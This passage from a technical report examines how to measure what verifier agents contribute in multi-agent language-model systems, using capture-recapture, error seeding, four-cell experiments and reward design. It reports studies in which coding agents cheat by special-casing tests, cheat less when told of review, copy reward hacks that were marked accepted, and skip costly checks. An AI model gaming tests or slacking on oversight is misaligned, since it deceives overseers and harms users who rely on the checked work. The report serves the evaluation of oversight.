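The method needs no answer key for the accepted work, but someone must check the findings first, because false alarms would inflate the counts. The evaluator also has to decide whether two verifiers have reported the same error. Counting two descriptions of one error as separate errors reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

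The estimate depends on the assumption that each verifier is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other finds it. If the documents contained another 40 errors that neither verifier could recognise, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20 and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100. The estimate is also too low when both verifiers tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, because they then share more errors than they would if their findings were independent. If the verifiers have different specialities, such as calculations and citations, they may share few errors, and the estimate will be too high.

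Capture-recapture has a mixed record in software inspection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimated defects, and proposed a correction based on earlier inspections.

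Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some errors to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with *k* inspectors, it is

estimated total = errors found + (*k* − 1)/*k* × errors found by exactly one inspector.

If four verifiers find 50 errors between them, 16 of which only one verifier found, the estimated total is 50 + 0.75 × 16 = 62. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reports that most evaluations favoured this approach, but that there was little experience of using it in practice. The method can't count errors that none of the verifiers is able to find.

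### Why language models miss the same errors

Human inspectors at least have different training and experience, but language models from different companies are more alike than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced 33% agreement. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

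Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 items. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under the clustering formula used earlier for defects in the same file. Some of the shared errors may be disputes about the answer key, which came from a majority vote among 100 people who often disagreed.

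Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of leading models like these and those of smaller open models was only 0.07.

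The following calculation shows what such correlations would do to capture-recapture. There are 200 errors, and each of two verifiers finds 140 of them.

| Correlation between misses | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 200 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.07 | 101 | 194 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.56 | 122 | 161 | 3 | 42 |

In the last row, an operator would conclude that only 3 errors remained when there were 42, and would estimate each verifier's recall at 87% when it was 70%. These correlations come from judging pairs of responses, so they may not match the correlation between two verifiers' misses on other work. An evaluator can measure that correlation on test cases with known errors, and see how far the method's estimate falls short, before relying on it in live use.

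A weaker second verifier that misses different errors from the first gives a less biased estimate than a strong one that misses the same errors, because the two-verifier formula does not require equal ability. If the weaker verifier finds very few errors, though, too few will be found by both to give a precise total. Both verifiers may also miss a whole class of error, so it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. If the estimate from two similar verifiers is that 30 errors remain, there are probably at least that many.

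### Planting errors in live work

Planting errors in the work, often called seeding, avoids the need for a second verifier. Suppose the operator plants 20 errors and the verifier finds 15 of them, along with 45 natural ones. If it finds natural errors at the same 75% rate, the total number of natural errors is

45 / 0.75 = 60,

and 15 remain. This is the capture-recapture calculation with the planted errors as the marked animals. The operator must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the work goes out.

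With only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 53–89%, so the total number of natural errors could be from about 51 to 85. Planting more errors narrows this interval, but it doesn't correct the estimate if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. If the verifier finds only half of the natural errors, there are 90 in total and 45 remain undetected, three times the estimate. Such a difference in detection rates is plausible, since the database system in Venkat and Anjali's study withheld planted failures far more often than the model's own wrong answers.

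Estimating each type of error separately removes part of the problem. Suppose the verifier finds 9 of the 10 wrong numbers and 6 of the 10 wrong citations among the 20 planted errors. If the 45 natural errors it found are 9 wrong numbers and 36 wrong citations, the estimate is 9/0.9 + 36/0.6 = 70, instead of 45/0.75 = 60. But a planted wrong number may still be more obvious than a natural one.

The difficulty of natural errors also matters when judging research on these methods. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, noted that earlier evaluations had used documents with a known number of defects, and called for tests on naturally occurring defects before the models were used in real development. An operator can test seeding on natural errors with a small random audit. If 75% of planted errors are found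 but the audit implies a recall of 50% on natural errors, the operator should trust the audit, provided it found enough errors for a reasonably precise estimate.

### Code repairs that passed the tests

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that had got past the usual checks. They ran seven coding-agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, on 150 Python security tasks. Each task was either to write secure code or to repair a known vulnerability. This produced 1,030 usable runs.

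The researchers first set aside code that did not parse or failed the available functional checks. They then examined the rest with Bandit, which searches Python code for known security problems, and with their own risk score. The score rises when, for example, code passes a user's input to a dangerous operation. The tools flagged 252 repairs. One researcher reviewed all of them by hand and confirmed 170 as insecure, including 39 with a partial defence that an attacker could probably get around. A second researcher independently classified 35 cases, and the two agreed substantially (kappa = 0.71).

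In one case, the task was to fix code that built a shell command from outside input. The agent added a limit on the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the repair passed.

The 170 cases don't give an error rate for coding agents, because the researchers chose tasks to cover many kinds of failure, not to represent ordinary work. They are also a minimum for these runs, because the researchers reviewed every flagged repair but none of the unflagged ones, which causes verification bias. To estimate how many vulnerabilities were missed, the study would need an audit of a random sample of the unflagged repairs. For example, if there were 400 unflagged repairs and an audit of 40 found 3 vulnerabilities, the estimate for all 400 would be about 30. Comparing the two tools' findings would not solve the problem, because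 both search for known patterns in code and may miss the same vulnerabilities.

Several of the systems included a reviewer agent, which rarely flagged the vulnerability in the 170 confirmed cases. The reviewers' recall may be higher than this suggests, because the sample contains only vulnerabilities that survived to the final code and excludes any that a reviewer caught and another agent fixed. To measure recall, the researchers would have to examine the code before review as well as after it.

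The systems also failed in similar ways. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven produced code with the same type of vulnerability, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. The cause may be the shared model or the shared prompts and tasks. Either way, using a second of these systems to check the first would often have left the same type of vulnerability in the code.

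## Allowing for agents that behave differently because they are checked

The estimates so far treat the generator's errors as given and measure how many the verifier stops. But adding a verifier can also change how many errors the generator makes. The generator may work more carefully because its output will be checked, or it may leave mistakes for the verifier to find. If it has access to earlier objections, it may stop making the errors that caused them. A list of the errors the verifier caught doesn't show these effects. Testing every verifier on the same saved answers doesn't show them either, because the errors in those answers are already fixed.

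### A four-cell experiment

To measure the effect of expecting a check, the evaluator can separately vary whether the generator's prompt mentions a verifier and whether the verifier is active. In the running example, the verifier cut errors from 20% to 14%. Suppose the generator did not know about the verifier. The table adds two ways the generator might react to being told, assuming the verifier still recovers the same share of failures and loses the same share of successes.

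| Generator | Final errors, verifier off | Final errors, verifier on |
|---|---|---|
| Not told | 20% | 14% |
| Told, and takes more care | 15% | 11% |
| Told, and takes less care | 24% | 17% |

A real experiment would produce only one of the two "told" rows, which makes four cells.

If the generator takes more care because it is checked, errors fall from 20% to 11%, a gain of 9 points. Even a log that traces every rejection to its final answer accounts for only 4 of those points, because the other 5 come from errors the generator avoided. If the generator takes less care, the log shows a gain of 7 points, but the true gain is 3 because the other 4 points only offset extra errors the generator made because it was checked.

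The cell with an active verifier and an uninformed generator shows whether to tell the generator about the check. With the careless generator, the operator should keep the verifier but delete the sentence that mentions the check, because deleting it would lower errors from 17% to 14%. With the careful generator, including the sentence lowers errors by 3 percentage points.

An ablation has to specify whether that sentence stays or is removed. Switching off the verifier but keeping the sentence would measure 4 points in the first case and 7 in the second. Removing both would measure 9 and 3, which are the right figures for deciding whether to have a verifier. Many multi-agent systems describe the whole team in every agent's prompt, so the generator's prompt may mention the verifier even if nobody intended it to.

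If the verifier judges only finished answers, both cells in each row can use the same first answers. Comparisons between rows need separate first answers, so they are again subject to chance variation. By Kotawala's formula, confirming the 5-point fall takes about 300 tasks if 10% of outcomes differ between the two sets of answers, and confirming a total gain of 3 points takes about 970 tasks if 11.2% differ.

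The "told, verifier off" cell also works only for a limited time in a system with memory, because the generator may notice that no objection ever arrives. The "not told, verifier on" cell works only until the first rejection, which reveals the check.

### Experiments on agents told about a review

Few experiments have tested how language models behave when they expect a review, and the two most relevant ones measure rule-breaking instead of honest mistakes. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave coding agents tasks with a visible test that contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated by special-casing, that is, writing code that returns the expected answer for one particular test input. Ghosh then added one sentence to its prompt and repeated the 60 tasks.

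| Added sentence | Tasks on which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to look for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 |
| This session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The agent cheated on 15 tasks only without the AI-reviewer notice and on one task only with it (p = 0.0005). In a later run that tested the recording notice alongside a new baseline, the agent cheated 6 times with the notice and 24 times without it, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of the first baseline.

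The agent usually cheated early. In the first study, 16 of 55 cheats by three models came before the agent had run any test. A notice that arrives with the verifier's first objection would therefore often be too late.

These results do not show that a notice makes honest work more accurate. Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 solvable tasks with every version of the prompt. It passed 29 without a notice, so adding one could have improved the score by at most one task, and only a large loss would have been detectable with 30 tasks.

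A second experiment found a less consistent effect. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that matched the specification and one that contradicted it. In half the runs, they told the model that a human auditor would review every file change. Across the five models in the planned analysis, this notice reduced the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, but the result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

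| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |

Ozer and Nti did not plan these comparisons by model in advance, so the results are better treated as a reason to test each generator than as settled facts about these five. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated here, so the notice could not reduce its cheating. It cheated on over a third of Ghosh's tasks, but that experiment used different tasks and instructions.

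In both experiments, a plain instruction worked better than a warning about review. Ghosh's lowest figure came from the sentence that mentioned no reviewer. When Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification took priority and that they should report any conflict, none cheated in 280 runs. An evaluator should therefore add a fifth condition to the four-cell experiment, with no verifier but with a prompt that asks for the behaviour the verifier is meant to encourage. If that prompt alone cuts errors from 20% to 15%, the evaluator should not credit those 5 points to the verifier.

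Evidence that expected review makes language models careless is weaker still. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy on GAIA tasks fell from 100% to 43% when the prompt named two other models as auditors. But the prompt also said that these auditors agreed on a wrong answer, so the fall shows conformity rather than the effect of merely expecting a check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not conform at all.

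Being watched can also change how agents write. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among GPT-5.2 agents and found that notices about monitoring or an audience affected vocabulary and message length. They did not measure accuracy. If a verifier accepts longer or more formal answers more readily, its rejection rate could fall while the error rate stays the same. Using an outside grader to grade the first answers in all four cells avoids mistaking that fall for an improvement in accuracy.

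It also helps to record how much the generator checks its own work. If it runs tests on 90% of tasks when it is alone and on 50% when it expects a verifier, the drop in testing is a likely cause of any rise in errors. The operator could then require the generator to run those tests before its work reaches the verifier.

### What the generator learns from past verdicts

A generator that keeps notes, shares a team record or goes through further training can learn from earlier objections, unlike one that starts each task afresh. Suppose the verifier objects once that a report mixes euros and dollars, and the generator adds a reminder to its notes. If the reminder prevents the same mistake in the next 50 reports, the log will still contain only one catch, so counting catches will understate the verifier's contribution.

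Removing the verifier after the generator has taken that note will undervalue the verifier, because the generator keeps the lesson. The evaluator should start both versions of the system with an empty memory and run them long enough for lessons to accumulate. Tasks that share a memory are also clustered, so the evaluator should assign whole copies of the system to run with or without the verifier. If ten copies handle 100 tasks each, the experiment has ten independent histories.

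Agents can also learn from acceptances, including mistaken ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied agents that could read a teammate's earlier work. All of them saw the same cheat, labeled "accepted", labeled "rejected" or unlabeled, with 84 agents in each condition. The paper reports that the "accepted" label led agents to cheat. A false acceptance may therefore do more harm than one wrong answer if later agents copy the accepted work.

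The generator may also learn what the verifier overlooks. If the verifier objects only to arithmetic errors, those may become rare while citation errors remain as common as before. The catch rate would then fall both because there are fewer errors and because a larger share of them are ones the verifier misses. A random audit of accepted work, as in the previous section, would reveal this change, but planted arithmetic errors would not.

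### What zero catches can mean

If the verifier catches no errors in 300 tasks, the rule of three used for audits puts the catch rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This doesn't limit the error rate, because the catch rate is the error rate multiplied by recall. The catch rate can be low because the generator makes few errors or because the verifier misses almost all of them.

| Explanation | Expected catches in 300 tasks | Chance of no catches | Expected finds among 10 planted errors |
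|---|---|---|---|
| Generator errs on 0.2% of tasks, recall 70% | 0.4 | 66% | 7 |
| Generator errs on 20% of tasks, recall 5% | 3 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Generator errs on 20% of tasks, verifier has stopped working | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The second row is not far-fetched. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the most lenient reviewers accepted over 90% of the wrong code.

False alarms offer a quick first check for faults. A verifier with a false-rejection rate of 5% should reject about 15 correct answers in 300 tasks, even if the generator makes no errors. A log with no rejections would be almost impossible, so the operator should look for a fault. This check does not work for a verifier that rarely raises false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, there is a 74% chance of no false alarms in 300 correct answers.

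A verifier can also become more lenient without any technical fault. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) warns against asking a model to judge work in a context where it has already made similar repairs. A verifier that handles many tasks in one long conversation may therefore catch fewer errors as the conversation goes on. Planting errors early and late in the conversation would show whether this happens, and starting a new conversation for each task avoids it.

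A few planted errors are enough to show whether the verifier has stopped working. A verifier with 70% recall would miss three independent planted errors in a row only 2.7% of the time. Detecting a gradual decline takes many more. The operator needs about 44 to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in recall from 70% to 50%.

The operator should plant each error after the generator has finished, so that the generator does not record it as its own. The operator should also keep planted errors out of the catch log, because otherwise a team could raise its apparent catch rate by planting more.

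### Rare threats in airport screening

Airport security offers a precedent. Screeners examine X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a real weapon, so counting the weapons they find reveals little about their ability. Many airports use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. The screener responds as usual, and the system then reveals that the threat was artificial. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners get regular practice and feedback.

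Practice matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A high detection rate in a test with many threats may therefore not carry over to real work.

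Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned part of this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. When volunteers could correct their previous response, they missed far fewer rare targets. Some volunteers had evidently seen the target but had got used to pressing "no". Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that letting people correct their responses did not remove the problem in their more difficult searches. Short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped.

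This research can't be applied directly to language models. A model that judges each answer in a new session has no record of how rare errors have been, so planted errors can measure its recall but won't keep it alert. They could help or harm a verifier with a long history or a memory. If a third of the recent work contained planted errors, the verifier might start to expect errors and reject more correct answers. The operator should therefore plant errors at a low rate and watch the false-rejection rate.

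### When the measure becomes a reward

A count of catches becomes less reliable once someone rewards the verifier for it. If the verifier in the running example gets one point for each wrong answer it rejects and loses none for false alarms, it earns 140 points, but it could earn 200 by rejecting every answer.

A penalty for false alarms can correct this. In the running example, the generator repairs half of the wrong answers that the verifier rejects and damages a quarter of the correct ones. If the verifier thinks an answer has a probability *π* of being wrong, rejecting it improves accuracy on average when

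0.5 × *π* > 0.25 × (1 − *π*), or *π* > 1/3.

A reward of 1 for a justified rejection and a penalty of 0.5 for a false one would make rejection profitable at the same point. The right penalty depends on the generator, the severity of errors and the resources needed for revision.

Even with the right penalty, rewarding the verifier for each catch favors working with a careless generator. If the generator's error rate falls to 15% because it expects review, a verifier with 70% recall catches 105 errors per 1,000 tasks. If expecting review instead raises the error rate to 24%, the verifier catches 168. The second case has 60% more catches, but the total gain is a third as large. If the generator shared in the reward, it could increase its own share by making errors that are easy to catch.

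Rewarding the whole team for correct final answers removes these incentives but creates an incentive to skip checking. The running example's verifier raises the number of correct answers from 800 to 860, but a verifier that accepts everything would still share in the reward for 800. Suppose the verifier receives half the value of each correct answer, and checking uses resources worth 0.04 correct answers per task. Checking adds 0.06 correct answers per task, so it benefits the team, but the verifier's share of that gain is only 0.03. If the verifier has to supply all of those resources itself, it is better off not checking.

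### The verifier's dilemma

*Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record. They earn money for adding a block but nothing for checking the blocks that others add. When checking takes a lot of computation, miners face the verifier's dilemma, because a miner who checks falls behind in the race for the next block and a miner who doesn't may accept an invalid transaction. If most miners skip the check, the record is no longer protected against invalid transactions.

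There is some evidence that language models respond to such incentives. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, set up a game in which an agent could either earn 0.35 points for itself or pay a fee to discover a danger facing another agent. Preventing the danger was worth 1 point to the team, and the experiment varied the agent's share of that point. Checking therefore paid off for the agent only if

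its share > 0.35 + the fee.

With a fee of 0.10, for example, the check cost 0.45 and brought the team 1 point, but an agent with a 40% share would lose by making it. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was slightly below the predicted break-even share, and always checked when it was slightly above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched near that point. Yet Opus still checked in 46% of all the cases where it lost more than it gained by checking, and Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of such cases.

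The game stated the payoffs explicitly, which few real prompts do. It therefore shows that some models will skip checks when they know they have an incentive to, but not that a verifier with an ordinary prompt is doing so.

Malenfant also shows that a reward for final success can nearly eliminate checking. An automatic method rewrote the prompt of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of decisions in which the model paid to check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the dangerous option always had the highest visible value, so the agents could avoid it without checking. The original score did not reveal that success depended on this pattern, but success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when it was reversed.

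### Truebit's deliberate errors

*A Scalable Verification Solution for Blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes how Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation on a blockchain, addresses the dilemma. One participant, the solver, performs a calculation, and others can check the answer and challenge it. If solvers are always honest, the checkers never find anything to challenge and have no reason to stay. Once they leave, a solver can cheat without being caught. Truebit therefore forces solvers to submit a wrong answer at random times and pays a jackpot to whoever detects it.

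If a check costs *c*, a share *q* of answers contain a planted error, and the checker finds a share *r* of them, checking pays for itself when the jackpot is larger than

*c* / (*q* × *r*).

If a check costs $0.05, 1% of tasks contain a planted error and the verifier catches 70% of those errors, the jackpot for catching one must exceed $7.14 for the expected reward to cover the cost of checking. Planting errors half as often would double that minimum.

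Truebit also has to stop checkers from claiming the jackpot several times under different names. If *k* checkers report the same planted error, each receives the full jackpot divided by 2^(*k* − 1). A checker who adds one false name collects two payments of half the size, so they gain nothing.

For a language model, the jackpot would be a training reward. The idea still works because planted errors have known answers, so the verifier can earn a reward even when the generator makes no mistakes. Truebit can settle any dispute by narrowing it to a single step of the calculation and having the network repeat that step, but there is often no such procedure for a report or a plan. A verifier trained only on planted errors might also learn to recognise how they were made without getting better at finding natural ones.

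### How training methods assign rewards

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, counted 56 methods whose main purpose is to assign credit when training a language model, of which only four were for multi-agent systems.

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, trains a planner and several workers. Each worker's reward combines the team's success, the validity of the worker's tool calls, and the difference between the team's result with and without that worker. This difference is a leave-one-out value, not a full Shapley value, despite the method's name. Using Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best method that gave every agent the same reward for success. The share of workers that harmed the result fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. The planner's credit counts only the workers that helped, so this part of its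 reward does not discourage it from using harmful ones.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained a "Thinker" that reasons about a problem and a "Solver" that gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, rewards the Thinker for the team's result minus the Solver's result when working alone, so a Thinker that adds nothing gets no reward even if the answer is right. With the main training algorithm, CCPO beat a shared reward on the 500 problems of MATH500 for all four models tested, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, one model improved from 20% to 35% while another fell from 57.5% to 45%. CCPO also needed extra computation to run the Solver alone, and the comparison did not correct for this.

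Neither system had a verifier, but the same difference would be easy to calculate for one. Removing a verifier means accepting the first answer, whereas removing the Solver leaves no answer, so Li and colleagues had to use another reward for the Solver. In the running example, the verifier would earn +1 for each of the 70 repairs, −1 for each of the 10 damaged answers and 0 on each of the other 920 tasks. An idle verifier would earn nothing. C3's comparison of alternative messages could provide a similar training signal.

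Two methods from 2025 do train a verifier. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a critic when a generator, which is not itself trained, produces a correct program after reading the criticism. After several rounds of revision, the generator's success rate was at best about double that of its first attempt. Some of this gain may come from the extra attempts. The reward discourages empty objections because they rarely lead to a correct program, but it also rewards the critic for working out the solution itself.

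*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier that lists the faults in a mathematical proof and gives the proof a score. At first the reward depended on whether the score matched an expert's, so the verifier could receive the full reward on a flawed proof while describing faults that did not exist. The researchers added a second model that checks whether the faults are real, and made its rating part of the reward. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Because that rating also comes from a model, people still need to check a sample of the reports.

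All of these rewards start from work the generator has already done, so none of them credits the verifier for errors the generator avoided because it expected a check. In the four-cell example, a reward based on the difference between the first and final answers would give 4 points to the verifier that made the generator careful by being present and 7 to the one that made it careless. To include the effect of expecting a check, the training process would have to compare whole runs in which the generator knows about the verifier with whole runs in which it doesn't. Each comparison would require a new first answer, and chance differences between those answers would make the reward much noisier.
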